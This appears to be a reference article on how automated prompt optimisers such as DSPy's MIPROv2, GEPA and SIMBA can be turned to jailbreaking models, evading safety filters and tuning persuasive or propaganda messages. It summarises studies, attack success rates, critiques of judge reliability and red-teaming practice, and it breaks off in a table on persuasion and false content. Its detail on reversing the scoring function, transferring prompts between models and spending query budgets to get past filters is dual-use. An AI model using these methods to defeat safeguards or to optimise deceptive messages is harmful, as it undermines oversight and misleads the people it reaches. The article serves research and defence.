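# Misuse of automated prompt optimisation: evading content filters, mass disinformation and social engineering

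## What automated prompt optimisation is

Automated prompt optimisation is the use of software to rewrite a prompt repeatedly and keep the versions that score better on a chosen measure. A prompt is the text that tells a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, what to do. Two instructions that mean the same thing to a person can produce quite different results from a model, and wording that works with one model may fail with another. People used to find good wording by trial and error, but since about 2020 researchers have been automating the search. Companies now use such programs to get good results from small, cheap models. The same software can be misused to find wording that draws a harmful answer from a model or makes a message better at deceiving its reader.

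### The loop

A run begins with a starting prompt, usually short and plain, and a set of tasks to try it on. The target model, whose answers the user wants to change, attempts each task under that prompt, and a judge scores the answers. The judge can be a few lines of code that compare each answer with the correct one, a second language model that grades against written criteria, or a person. The optimiser, usually a language model itself, then uses the prompt and its results to propose a new version. The new version is tested and scored in the same way, and a rule decides whether to keep it. This cycle repeats until the budget runs out. The run changes only the prompt and leaves the target model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, fixed.

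In symbols, the loop searches for

s* = argmax over s of the average, across tasks x, of J(x, M(s, x))

Here s is a prompt and x is one task, such as an email to sort. M is the target model, and M(s, x) is its answer when given prompt s and task x. J is the judge, which takes the task and the answer and returns a score, often between 0 and 1. "Argmax" means the value of s that gives the highest average score, and s* is that prompt.

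No program can be sure of finding s*, so in practice an optimiser looks for a good s. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) lists the obstacles: any string of text is a possible prompt, the optimiser has no access to the model's internals, and users tend to have few examples and a limited number of model calls.

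In a hypothetical example, a shop wants a model to sort customer emails into four categories and has 100 emails that staff have already sorted by hand.

| Version | Change to the prompt | Correct out of 100 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "Sort this email into billing, delivery, returns or other." | 62 | Starting point |
| 1 | Adds a rule: a request to send back an item counts as a return, even if it mentions a refund | 71 | Keep |
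| 2 | Adds to version 1 a rule that any mention of a payment means billing | 68 | Reject, go back to version 1 |
| 3 | Adds to version 1 two correctly sorted emails as worked examples | 78 | Keep |

The payment rule sounded sensible and probably corrected a few billing emails, but it sent more of the others to the wrong place. The optimiser didn't need to predict this, because it showed up in the score. The run used 400 answers from the target model (four versions, 100 emails each) and three proposals from the optimiser. The final score of 78 slightly overstates how well the prompt sorts, because the loop picked version 3 for doing well on these particular emails. The shop would need to test the prompt on a fresh batch to get a fairer measure.

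### DSPy and its optimisers

Much of this work now runs on DSPy, a framework in which developers write a language-model application as a program and leave the wording of the prompts to an optimiser. A user supplies the program, a scoring function and some example inputs, and five or ten inputs can be enough to start. According to DSPy's documentation, a typical simple run costs about $2 and takes around ten minutes. Heavier runs can cost hundreds of dollars, according to DSPy's guide *Optimizers*. The optimisers most relevant to what follows are MIPROv2, GEPA and SIMBA.

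MIPROv2 first runs the unoptimised program many times and saves the runs that scored well as possible worked examples for the prompt. A language model then reads the program's code, the data and the saved runs, and drafts candidate instructions. Finally, the optimiser tests combinations of instructions and examples on small batches of tasks, and uses the scores to train a statistical model that predicts which untried combinations are likely to score well. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues built the original MIPRO, which beat the baseline optimisers on five of seven test programs, by as much as 13% in accuracy. In an informal run by DSPy's developers, MIPROv2 raised a question-answering program's score from 24% to 51%.

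GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each attempt because its judge can return a written comment, such as an error message or a grader's note, along with the score. A language model reads the prompt, the record of what the program did and the comment, then rewrites the instruction. GEPA keeps any version that scores best on at least one task and draws its next starting point from that pool, because always building on the current top scorer tends to keep the search stuck on one idea. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA's rule gained about 12 points over the starting prompts, while always building on the top scorer gained about 6. Across six benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53 to 65, while MIPROv2 reached 59.

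DSPy's tutorial *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* gives a toy example of what such a run produces. The task is to write haiku, and the scoring function checks things like syllable counts, use of the present tense and avoidance of the first person. The optimiser turned a one-sentence instruction into a long brief that spells out much of what the scoring function checks. With that brief, a small model's score rose from 78.1% to 90.1%, above the 82.4% that a larger model scored without optimisation.

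SIMBA works on small batches of tasks. It runs each task several times and picks out those whose scores vary most between attempts, presumably because a small change in wording could change their results. For each of these tasks, it either writes a new rule or adds a successful attempt as a worked example, according to DSPy's reference page. With the default settings, it makes up to about 3,300 attempts before a final check. GEPA's runs on Qwen3 8B took between about 1,800 and 7,100 attempts.

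Those counts matter for misuse because an attacker who optimises directly against a commercial service has to send it thousands of requests, which the service can see. Attackers may be able to avoid this by optimising prompts on another model first. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts on Qwen3 8B, then used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, where they still raised scores by 9 points on average. That result is for ordinary tasks and doesn't show whether prompts that defeat one model's safety measures also work on another.

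### Where the idea came from

Early versions needed access to the model's internals. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added a few extra words to every input given to fill-in-the-blank language models such as BERT. It used the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output, to estimate which replacement words would make the right answer more likely. It then tested the most promising candidates and kept the best one. When sorting film reviews into positive and negative, BERT scored 63.2% with a handwritten prompt and 82.3% with the automated one. The resulting prompts were gibberish, and the best one for RoBERTa, a related model, added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" to each review.

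That approach was no use to someone who could reach a model only through a company's interface. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for gradients by having a language model propose instructions in plain English and scoring each one by the results it produced. The paper states the goal in the same form as the formula above. The selected instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks in one test suite. Further rounds of rewriting improved little on the first batch of proposals, which is surprising given later work.

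Later optimisers made the extra rounds worthwhile by giving the proposing model more information. *Bandit-Based Prompt Design Strategy Selection Improves Prompt Optimizers* (Ashizawa, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) describes several of them. ProTeGi collects the target model's wrong answers and asks a second model what to fix. OPRO supplies a history of earlier prompts with their scores, and EvoPrompt combines and mutates prompts from a population. The paper also introduces a method that learns which standard prompt-writing tips help on a given task.

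*Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2024) replaces the numeric score with a user's preferences. The user picks the better of two answers, and the optimiser learns from these choices. The experiments used simulated preferences instead of real people, so they show that the method can learn from comparisons, but not how patient or consistent a human judge would be. Still, the design allows a loop to optimise for qualities that a person can recognise but not define.

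### The same loop with a different score

The formula allows any J. If J runs from 0 to 1, replacing it with 1 − J makes the loop search for the worst prompt instead of the best, with no other changes needed. As early as 2022, *PromptAttack* reused AutoPrompt's search to choose words that made a model's predictions worse.

Agrawal and colleagues ran the same reversal with GEPA on a harmless target. They rewarded the optimiser for lowering scores on competition mathematics, provided the prompt did not contradict the task and still contained everything needed to solve it. GEPA automatically found a single instruction, padded with irrelevant trivia, that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 problems from 76% to 10%. The drop is weak evidence of the model's mathematical ability, because most of the failed responses ended with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.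 But a person reading the prompt would have seen nothing wrong with it beyond some clutter.

Prompt optimisation needs little change to pursue a harmful target. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) used the same objective, but made J a score for how dangerous an answer is. They ran MIPROv2, GEPA and SIMBA against models' safety measures.

Some developers of optimisers for ordinary purposes have acknowledged this. Lin and colleagues wrote that attackers could use their algorithm to "find prompts for jailbreaking LLMs", meaning prompts that get harmful answers past a model's safety measures, and left the safeguards to future research. Ashizawa and colleagues wrote that a misused optimiser might help produce malware and fake news, and that at present it is "extremely difficult to reduce this risk", though they expect the benefit to well-meaning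 users to be larger. Agrawal and colleagues were more hopeful about their reversed search, presenting it as a way to stress-test models and gather examples for safety training.

Neither warning is supported by an experiment, and Ashizawa and colleagues do not explain why the risk is so hard to reduce. A plausible reason is that an optimiser handles text and numbers, and the user writes the scoring function that determines whether a high number means a well-sorted email or a dangerous answer. A developer could add a check for harmful goals, but the code for several of these tools is public, so a user could remove it. It seems more realistic to put the defence in the target model and the service around it, which the attacker does not control.

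### Safety filters and how to measure them

A safety filter is anything that stops a harmful answer, and there are two kinds. Trained refusals are built into the model's weights by rewarding it during training for declining harmful requests. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads the user's input or the model's output and blocks what it classifies as harmful. If a service uses both, an attack needs a prompt that the model will answer, and the classifier must let both the prompt and the answer through. An input that gets past these filters is called a jailbreak. An optimiser gives a refused or blocked prompt a low score and tries another version.

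Most outsiders have only black-box access: they can send prompts and see replies or refusals, but cannot inspect the model's internals. AutoPrompt would not work with this level of access, but newer optimisers that change only the prompt also work on closed commercial models, according to the DSPy guide. Outsiders are still limited by their query budget, the number of requests they can send before running out of money, time or accounts.

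Attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds within its query budget. The rate is hard to interpret without the budget, because an attack that succeeds on 5% of requests with one try each may succeed on far more with a thousand tries each. An average harm score doesn't show how many requests succeeded. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the answers were fully harmful and half were refusals, or that every answer was borderline.

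Evaluating a defence requires both its recall, the share of real attacks it catches, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags or blocks. Either is easy to perfect alone, since a filter that blocks everything has a recall of 100%. Because attacks are rare, the false-positive rate also has to be much lower than one might expect. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The filter catches 90 attacks but also flags 9,999 harmless requests, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is a real attack.

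## What happens when the score rewards harmful answers

At a student research workshop in March 2026, Shamsi and colleagues presented a study that used three ordinary DSPy optimisers, MIPROv2, GEPA and SIMBA, to search for prompts that made models' answers more dangerous. The searches worked on all four models tested, though the size of the effect varied widely. Gaps in the study limit what can be concluded from its numbers.

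### The experiment

The searches used 150 harmful questions, half from HarmfulQA and half from JailbreakBench, two public collections used to test whether models refuse. The optimisers rewrote only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user message. The aim was therefore to find one set of instructions that would make a model answer harmful questions in general. Someone who found it could reuse it on new questions without another search.

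Two of the target models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, have weights that anyone can download. Google and Anthropic offer the other two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, only as services. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, read each question and answer and returned a danger score from 0 to 1. A clear refusal scored 0, practically useful help towards a harmful goal scored 0.6 or more, and detailed step-by-step help scored above 0.9. The score did not depend on whether the information was correct.

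| Target model | Starting prompt | After MIPROv2 | After GEPA | After SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.090 | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.469 | 0.623 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.774 |

Every optimiser raised the average score on every model. Claude was the most resistant, but SIMBA still raised its score to more than seven times the starting value. In one of the paper's examples, Claude first refused to advise on interfering with a court, but with the optimised prompt it offered specific ways to do it.

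Gemini's average score was 0.645 before any optimisation, which is already in the range for practically useful help. In Shamsi and colleagues' table, only Claude had the stronger baseline safety that they attribute to the closed models. Gemini's score then rose the least, partly because it had the least room to rise. SIMBA closed 36% of the gap between Gemini's starting score and 1, slightly more than the 32% it closed for Claude.

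The starting prompt may explain some of this, because it already told the models to answer. The starting scores therefore don't show how the models behave with no system prompt, or with one a company would normally write. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

### How far to trust the numbers

An ordinary user of a chat app could not have run this attack, because the company that runs the app writes the system prompt. Developers who pay to build on a model can usually write their own, and so can anyone who runs an open model on their own computer. The scores for open models overstate the danger the attack adds, because anyone who controls the weights can remove the refusals altogether. *RISE* (2026), a study of attacks on image generators, used an "uncensored" version of a larger Qwen model to rewrite its prompts, because the commercial model used in an earlier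 method now refuses. The results for Claude and Gemini matter more, but they come from developer access and don't show what would get through a finished product with its own classifiers.

The study's weakest point is its judge, GPT-5.1. Shamsi and colleagues checked 25 of its scores by hand and agreed with them, but that is fewer than two checks per combination of model and prompt, of which the study compared 16. Even if all 25 scores were right, the judge's error rate could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. The reviewers also seem to have seen the judge's score while reading, which makes it easier to agree.

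Shamsi and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 both to guide the search and to grade the results. An optimiser keeps whatever the judge scores highly, even when the judge is wrong, so a search can end with answers that only look harmful to that judge. In an extreme example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), one attack method succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model that graded the content. Many of the "successful" answers only repeated the request. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a separate judge for the final grading where possible, which Shamsi and colleagues did not do.

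Language-model judges can fail badly too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on answers to attacks, then tested four safety judges on a sample that was half harmful and half harmless. The judges did little better than chance. Human ratings of harm also stayed roughly flat as the attacks went on, so the extra searching had not clearly made the answers more harmful. The cases were hard by design, though, because the labels covered only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which left out plain refusals that are easy to judge. The four judges were also older and smaller models than GPT-5.1.

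I would therefore expect some inflation in Shamsi's scores, but not enough to explain the largest changes.

Grading errors could account for all of Qwen's rise only if GPT-5.1 misgraded most of the answers, which seems unlikely for a strong model with detailed grading instructions. A small change, such as Gemini's rise of 0.059 under MIPROv2, is easier to doubt.

It is also unclear whether the optimised prompts work on new questions. Shamsi and colleagues describe 150 training questions and an "evaluation set", but don't say whether the two overlap. If they do, the scores are somewhat too high, for the same reason as the email-sorting score in the earlier example. MIPROv2 and SIMBA could raise the scores further, because both can put past answers into the prompt as worked examples, and one of these might be a harmful answer to a test question. A prompt has room for only a few examples, so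 this would probably have little effect on an average over 150 questions.

The study also has no baseline for simply repeating a request. A model's answers vary between attempts, so an attacker can sometimes get a harmful answer just by asking again. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old and small model, 100 times each with the same wording. None of the requests had succeeded on a single try. After 100 tries, half had produced at least one answer that the language-model judge counted as harmful, or about 42% according to an informal manual check.

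Repeating a question doesn't raise the average, so repetition can't explain the averages in the table. It does matter for an attacker who wants one harmful answer and has to choose between optimising the prompt and repeating the question. Finding out which works better would require giving both approaches the same number of requests, and Shamsi and colleagues don't report how many their searches used.

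*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison with other attack methods, allowing each up to 100 requests per question on five models. Small random changes to the question succeeded 81.3% of the time on average, more often than six of the seven methods that used a language model to search for better prompts. The seventh succeeded 98.7% of the time and needed only about four requests per question, so a clever search can help a great deal, but many do not. Even this result depends on the judge. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, random variation had the highest success rate of any attack until the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms, and then it had the lowest.

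The results from Shamsi and colleagues don't support their claim that the optimisers ranked in the same order on every model, with SIMBA first, GEPA second and MIPROv2 third. SIMBA did come first every time, but MIPROv2 beat GEPA on both Llama and Qwen, by 0.269 on Qwen. The comparison was also uneven, because MIPROv2 ran on a heavier preset than GEPA. Each optimiser ran with only one random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. In *Does DSPy prompt optimization weaken adversarial robustness?*, the blogger imranahamed (2026) ran a related experiment on whether ordinary optimisation weakens a model's security. It at first showed a clear order among three DSPy optimisers, but the order disappeared after two more seeds, and MIPROv2 and GEPA tied.

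### Why fixed tests understate the risk

Many published safety scores come from sending each prompt on a fixed list of harmful prompts once and counting the harmful answers. This takes little effort and lets people compare models on the same questions, but it only represents attackers who give up after one refusal. A real attacker can read the refusal, change the request and try again. Even if the attacker learns nothing between tries, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 independent attempts.

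A tester who used only the starting prompt would have reported an average danger of 0.090 for Qwen and might have called the model fairly safe. After an optimiser revised the prompt, the same model scored 0.792. Its weights had not changed, so the tester would have missed a weakness that was already there.

A list of known attacks can mislead in the same way. *RISE* re-ran two earlier attacks on image generators, which succeeded 96% and 92% of the time on open models but never on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. A tester with only those two attacks might have concluded that DALL·E 3 was secure without having tried any others. *TYPO* (2026) studies another kind of attack, aimed at closed commercial generators, in which the harmful content is readable text inside the picture instead of an unsafe scene.

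The broadest comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks comes from Cisco, a networking and security company. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five companies. In the single-turn test, each model had one chance to answer each of 2,006 prompts. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could respond to the model's replies. The table shows the attack success rates for seven of the models.

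| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally safe in the single-turn column, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in multi-turn conversations, which a buyer relying on single-turn scores would have missed. The two Grok rows are the same model with reasoning on and off, and turning it on halved the multi-turn failure rate.

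Amazon's three Nova models, by contrast, did better in the multi-turn test, by 26 to 35 percentage points. This is unexpected because an attacker who can hold a conversation can also stop after one message, so on the same requests, multi-turn attacks should succeed at least as often. The two tests probably differed in their prompts and attack types as well as in the number of turns, so the gap between the columns doesn't isolate the effect of persistence. It still shows that a single-turn score is a poor guide to how a model will do in a longer exchange.

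Other features of the study probably raise the rates. Cisco's researchers chose prompts partly because they were known to work, and they tested the models without the filters that a finished product might have. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI Defense, a security product for AI applications. The findings are meant to inform that product, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026). The figures are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often real attacks succeed, though none of this makes them wrong.

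Cisco's attackers adapted within a conversation, whereas an optimiser can start afresh with each version of a prompt. Recent automated searches have also achieved high success rates. With ten requests per question, the method in *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) had an average success rate of 89.8% on five open models, and rates of 19% on Claude Haiku 5.5, 66% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 78% on GPT-4.1 mini. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed search algorithms that had a fixed computing budget and full access to the target's internals. These algorithms got up to 80% of 40 harmful requests past an open OpenAI safety classifier, compared with less than 50% for existing algorithms.

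Which attack looks stronger can depend on the query budget. In one comparison by He and colleagues, a method that used a language model to search had a success rate of 60.5% after five requests, compared with 43.5% for random variation. After 100 requests, random variation was ahead, at 96.0% compared with 91.5%. Plotting success rate against the number of requests would show this reversal, which a single success rate for each method would hide.

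Researchers disagree about what to put on the horizontal axis. He and colleagues count requests to the target model, since every black-box attack has to make them and the service can limit them. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) uses computing power, which also captures the work an attacker does elsewhere. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) converts the effort into money, by estimating what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on a set share of requests in a given area. Its estimate is roughly

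cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

If each attempt cost 2 cents and an attacker had to try 200 candidates 50 times each, the search would cost $200. Money is the easiest unit for a company to act on, but prices change and the estimate covers only the attacks tested. The number of requests seems the most useful measure for a commercial service, because its defenders can see it too.

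Fixed tests are still useful because they are cheap enough to run on every new version of a model and can quickly show that something has got worse. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) makes such tests more informative by testing each harmful prompt twice, as written and after applying an attack technique, and measuring how much the model's safety drops. But if the altered prompts stay the same for every model, the test still can't adjust a prompt after a model refuses it.

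### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's agreement, to find weaknesses before someone else does. It is the main legitimate use of an optimiser that rewards harmful answers, and Shamsi and colleagues present their method as red-teaming.

A developer can run the same search as an attacker, using a test copy of the model with its filters in place, and save every prompt that seems to succeed. People then check the answers, because a careless judge can report failures that don't exist. The developer uses the confirmed cases to train the model to refuse, or to train a classifier, and then tests harmless requests to make sure the model doesn't now refuse too much. Finally, the developer runs the search again from scratch, because re-running only the old prompts wouldn't show whether the model had learned to refuse anything else.

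Developers can search for as long as they like without losing an account, look inside the model and pay experts to judge the answers. Outside researchers risk losing access. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models partly because sending them harmful requests often led to account suspensions. Controls that hinder attackers can therefore also block independent testing, unless the company makes an exception.

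A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. If the optimiser finds a jailbreak and a person confirms that the answer is harmful, the weakness is real. If it finds nothing, the model may be robust, or the optimiser may have been too weak or run out of budget. *Claudini* argues that every new defence should at least face an automated search designed to beat it. That seems a sensible minimum, but the agents in that work made most of their progress by recombining published attacks and did much worse without a library of them. A defence that survives such a search could therefore still fail against a new kind of attack.

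The project also released its attacks and code, which lets other developers test their own systems but also gives attackers the same tools. The risk is greatest for models with public weights, because the algorithms need access to the target model's internals.

Conley and Chang suggest that a company could hold back a release if the success rate rises by more than 3 percentage points in one of the areas where attacks work best. It could also require a manual review when a model's single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points, as they did for eight of the 15 models.

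Developers can also use the loop to improve defences by rewarding safer behaviour. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025) used DSPy to tune a prompt for detecting jailbreaks, and *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) rewrote image prompts to avoid unsafe pictures while keeping what the user wanted. A defence tuned this way needs the same testing as any other. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), researchers used several optimisers to write prompts for a safety filter, then gave attackers repeated tries at evading it. The filter with MIPROv2's prompt missed 80% of attacks by the 40th try, and the one with GEPA's prompt reached the same rate by the 100th. A method that limited missed attacks during tuning kept the rate at or below 7% through 100 tries, although its formal guarantee doesn't cover repeated attempts.

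An optimiser can also end up rewarding harmful answers without its owner knowing. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2026) found that tampering with the feedback an ordinary optimiser learns from raised the attack success rate by as much as 48 percentage points. Inserting fake scores, which requires no access to the real scoring system, raised it by 23 points. A simple defence that highlights parts of the optimiser's input cut that increase to 7 points.

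## Optimising deceptive messages for an audience

In the attacks described so far, the judge scored how harmful a model's answer was. If it instead scores how well a message persuades a reader, the optimiser targets the reader's judgement rather than a safety filter. Someone could use this in an influence operation, a coordinated attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it.

Prompt optimisation mainly affects how persuasive a text is, and has less effect on how much text is produced or how many people see it. Warnings about AI and disinformation often conflate these three effects.

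### Volume, persuasion and reach

An operator who only wants more text hardly needs an optimiser. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) took the main claims of 1,000 news articles and asked three models to write a propaganda article on each. A classifier labelled 99% of the articles from GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those from Llama 3.1. Telling GPT-4o beforehand not to write propaganda made almost no difference.

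Those models are old, and some later ones refuse more often. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, describes attempts to draw misinformation from eight models. The attempts succeeded with 5.75% of prompts on Claude Sonnet 4, 74.25% on DeepSeek-R1 and 80% on an open model deliberately altered to remove its refusals. Prompt optimisation might raise the lowest of these figures, since Shamsi and colleagues used it to get more harmful answers, but switching to a model that doesn't refuse would be easier.

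The reach of a deceptive message depends on things a prompt cannot supply, such as accounts, followers, advertising money and a platform's ranking algorithm. An optimiser can aim for messages that people are likely to share, which may increase reach a little, but only if somebody sees the first post.

A rough formula shows how persuasion and reach combine:

total change in opinion ≈ people reached × average change per person

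Suppose 10,000 people see a message that moves each of them by 2 points on a 100-point scale. Making the message 27% more persuasive raises the average shift to 2.54 points, which has the same total effect as showing the original to 2,700 more people. Showing the original to 100,000 people instead would multiply the total effect by ten. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) argues that exposure to real digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness per exposure, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion.

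### How much the prompt matters

The best evidence on persuasive prompts comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, using a language model with web search whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

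Each conversation used one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The models moved opinion by 8.34 points when given a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.60 points (27% more) with the best prompt, which told them to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some prompts based on established theories of persuasion did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, which is surprisingly little given the public worry about it.

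Post-training, meaning further training of a model that can already write, raised persuasion by up to 51%. The more successful method used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model drafted at least 12 versions of each reply, and the program sent the one with the highest prediction. This method raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. It added much less to the persuasiveness of leading commercial models.

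People wrote all eight prompts, so the study shows that prompts matter but not what an automated search would add. The reply-picking method is the closest to such a search because it scores candidates and keeps the best one, but it only chose between replies written under the same prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that choosing across prompts as well would work better, but they didn't test this.

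The gains came with a loss of accuracy. Under the fact-heavy prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. Picking replies for persuasiveness also lowered accuracy in the Llama models, by about 2 points. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the gains. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims, true or false, predicted persuasion. GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation with the fact-heavy prompt and fewer than 10 with the others, and its accuracy may have fallen because it ran short of true ones.

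These effects were measured in paid participants who gave a chatbot several minutes of attention, much more than most propaganda gets. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. AI's effect also faded in the 2026 experiments, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months.

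Whether AI persuades better than people also seems to depend on the format. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found no significant difference. In the 2026 experiments, AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' reply length and writing speed. An operator posting short messages would therefore probably get less from an optimised prompt than the 27% suggests.

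### An automated search for persuasive messages

In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026) collected 20 pro-Russian propaganda narratives about the war in Ukraine and automated the search for prompts that would make a model write good replies to counter each one.

Their system follows the usual loop. A model wrote a reply, and 18 simulated readers, each imitating a real pro-Russian account on X, scored it from 0 to 100 and listed its good and bad points. A mediator agent condensed the comments into five good points and five bad ones. A manager agent used these points and the scores to rewrite the prompt. Each search ran for up to 25 rounds and stopped early after eight without improvement. The researchers chose a hostile audience because they reasoned that a reply that impressed committed supporters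 of Russia should also work on less committed readers.

They ran a separate search for each narrative and each of three goals: persuasiveness, emotional engagement and shareability. At full length, these 60 searches would need 27,000 readings. Hiring people for this would have been impractical, but simulated readers were cheap enough to make the search possible.

For the five narratives about NATO and Western aggression, persuasiveness scores fluctuated without steady gains. Emotional engagement rose and then levelled off, while shareability rose quickly and later slipped slightly. Across the whole study, persuasiveness was the hardest of the three to improve, which the researchers attributed to the stubbornness of the simulated readers.

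The simulated scores did poorly in the first check with real people, in which two political science students compared 360 pairs of messages from the search. The students' choices matched the scores for persuasiveness only when the two scores were far apart, and matched little or not at all for emotional engagement and shareability. The students complained of unnatural phrasing, grammatical errors and nonsensical metaphors in messages that the simulated readers had scored highly.

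The researchers then added instructions on natural and coherent writing to the refined prompts. In a second check, the same two students compared messages from the refined prompts with messages from the starting prompts. They preferred the refined version 82% of the time for persuasiveness, 81% for emotional engagement and 84% for shareability, where guessing would give 50%. When both messages came from the same kind of prompt, the students showed no clear preference.

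This is good evidence that the finished prompts were better, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the search. Only the refined prompts included the new writing instructions, so some of the preference may come from fixing the grammar. The students also reported only which message they found more convincing, so the result doesn't show whether the messages changed their minds.

In a final experiment, simulated readers rated how persuasive the pro-Russian narratives themselves were. The average rating was 91 with no reply attached, 57 with a reply from an unrefined general prompt and 50 with a reply from a refined one. The readers were the same 18 personas that had guided the search, although a different model now played them. As with the judge in Shamsi and colleagues' study, using them for both the search and the evaluation probably makes the result look better than it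 is.

Kronfeld and colleagues published their code and starting prompts but withheld the refined prompts, because those could make other people's messages more persuasive. They also withheld their full list of rhetorical techniques and the material behind the simulated readers. They acknowledge that the same design could optimise harmful messages, since it accepts any message, simulated audience and score. They think it adds convenience more than new ability, and mainly offers "a lower-cost substitute for audience testing".

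That seems right, and it limits how much the withholding achieves. The refined prompts are for answering 20 particular narratives, so a propagandist would have little direct use for them. The method can be reused, however, and it is public. Someone who wanted to misuse it would have to build an audience and pay for a new search, which would be a nuisance but would not stop a well-funded operation.

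### What happens to the truth

Nobody measured whether this search made the messages less accurate. Kronfeld and colleagues found that the refined messages were no more toxic than ones written by experts, but did not fact-check them. Two other studies, which changed the model's weights rather than its prompt, suggest what to expect when the score comes from an audience and does not measure accuracy.

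In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small open models competed for the approval of a simulated audience by writing sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o mini played twenty audience members, who each chose between two versions of every message. The researchers trained the models on the winning versions and, in one variant, also on the audience's comments. Another model checked the messages for claims that the source material didn't support. The table shows the results of the variant with comments.

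| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign messages | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Campaign messages | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

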